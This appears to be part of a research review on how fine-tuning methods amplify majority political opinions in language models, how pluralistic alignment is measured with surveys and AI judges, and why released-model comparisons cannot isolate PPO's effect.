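Liu and colleagues built 11 training sets from OpinionQA questions on which two groups' most common answers differ, such as those of Democrats and Republicans. The share of examples with the first group's answer rose from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 10. They then trained three base models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using supervised fine-tuning alone or followed by DPO, GRPO or both. They did not test PPO.

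Agreement with the first group is the number of answers that matched that group divided by the number that matched either group. If 70 per cent of the training examples favour the first group and the model agrees with it 90 per cent of the time, training has amplified the imbalance by 20 percentage points.

On questions that the training data covered, every training sequence amplified the majority view. The effect was weakest when GRPO came last and stronger after supervised fine-tuning alone or a final round of DPO. The agreement score uses only a model's most probable answer, which alone could turn a 70/30 split into 100/0, but Liu and colleagues report the same pattern with the full distribution of answers. Supervised fine-tuning can therefore weaken a minority view before any reward model or KL penalty is involved.

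The models still moved towards the majority group on questions the training data didn't cover, but by less. Letting the models reason before answering reduced the amplification in both cases, though the group with more examples still had more influence.

Some kinds of training made the imbalance harder to correct. Liu and colleagues started with 11 versions of Llama that ranged from almost complete agreement with Republicans to almost complete agreement with Democrats. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on roughly balanced data brought every version to equal agreement with both parties. DPO on balanced data left them close to where they started, and to reach equal agreement, an extreme version needed data that clearly favoured the opposing group. When training included GRPO, some versions couldn't reach it with any mixture of data.

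*Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026) tested a way of writing better prompts for models that have to take a requested viewpoint. A base model labels example questions as a member of a given group might, choosing labels that fit together well, and a chat model reads these examples before answering a new question. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the chat model predicted a country's most common answer in GlobalOpinionQA 71.7 per cent of the time, compared with 71.2 per cent when the examples used real survey answers. On OpinionQA, where the groups were political parties, the figures were 81.9 and 81.0 per cent.

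Both kinds of example worked better than only naming the group, but not for every group. Results improved a lot for Turkey and Jordan, didn't improve significantly for Nigeria and Russia, and got worse for Brazil. They improved for Democrats and Republicans but not for Independents. The measure also counts only each group's most common answer, so a model could score 100 per cent without representing any minority view within a country or party.

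### Do survey answers predict what a chatbot writes?

Santurkar and colleagues did not settle whether results from multiple-choice questions carry over to conversation. They cite work in which tuned models' liberal leanings also appeared in other settings. But their refusal figures suggest that the format matters. Developers discourage chatbots from taking sides on contentious issues, yet the tuned models rarely refused to pick an option, with refusal rates as low as 1 to 2 per cent.

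A chatbot that sets out all three positions on car-free streets may look as if it has only one opinion on a survey, where it has to choose one letter. A survey can also mislead in the other direction, because a model might spread its probability over the letters as the public does but write nearly the same essay every time. Wu and Bodhwani warn that the probabilities of option letters, the shares of sampled answers and the percentages a model reports when asked are three different measurements.

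None of the studies above tests the same models on the same questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended formats to check whether the same groups are represented worst. Until one does, multiple-choice results are best used to find groups and topics that need a closer look. For a chatbot that gives advice, the main test should use open-ended answers.

### Can an AI judge stand in for minority raters?

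How reliable a model is as a judge depends on what it has to decide. Recognising that an answer supports immigration mostly requires understanding the text. *Value Drifts* reports that two of its researchers checked 100 of GPT-4o's classifications and agreed with 92 per cent. It is much harder to decide whether an immigrant, or someone who wants less immigration, would feel that the answer represents them.

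An AI judge's overall agreement with human ratings can hide poor agreement with the minority whose values are being tested. Ali and colleagues' AI judge had 85 per cent agreement, but a judge could reach that figure by matching the majority's ratings 90 per cent of the time and those of a 10 per cent minority only 40 per cent of the time. Mahbub and colleagues also report a pooled figure for OvertonBench, a 2025 test of open-ended political answers. Its AI judge's scores have a correlation of 0.88 with human ratings, which doesn't show how well the judge does for each group.

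Asking the judge to imagine being a member of the minority may not help, because models take on some requested viewpoints better than others. A judge trained on the same kind of data as the chatbot may also miss the same problems, and so approve answers it should reject.

A cheaper compromise is to have members of each group judge a few hundred pairs and report the AI judge's agreement with each group separately. The developer can then use the AI judge for the remaining judgments in groups it often agrees with, and keep paying people in the other groups.

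### Why a gap between released models doesn't isolate PPO

*Beyond Reverse KL* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) cites Santurkar and colleagues as finding that RLHF with a KL penalty leads to a limited range of political views. The OpinionQA results can't establish that, because davinci and text-davinci-003 differ in everything OpenAI did between them, including the demonstrations, the raters and the reward model. Text-davinci-002 also matched all four groups in the table better than text-davinci-001 did, so the scores didn't fall steadily from one tuned model to the next.

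Later experiments make the attribution even harder. Bhatia and colleagues greatly changed a model's positions with supervised fine-tuning alone. Liu and colleagues trained small models on 5,000 answers that a politically skewed Llama had given to school maths problems, and the small models moved towards the Llama's opinions. They found the same effect with two other sets of tasks unrelated to politics. Two released models could therefore differ because their developers used different AI models to write the training data.

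To measure PPO's own effect, a developer has to start several runs from the same fine-tuned model, with the same prompts and reward model, and change only β or the length of training. Repeating each setting with different random seeds shows how much of the difference is due to chance. In the nearest published example, Bhatia and colleagues compared runs with different values of β, but they tracked the positions the model took, not whether members of any group preferred its answers.
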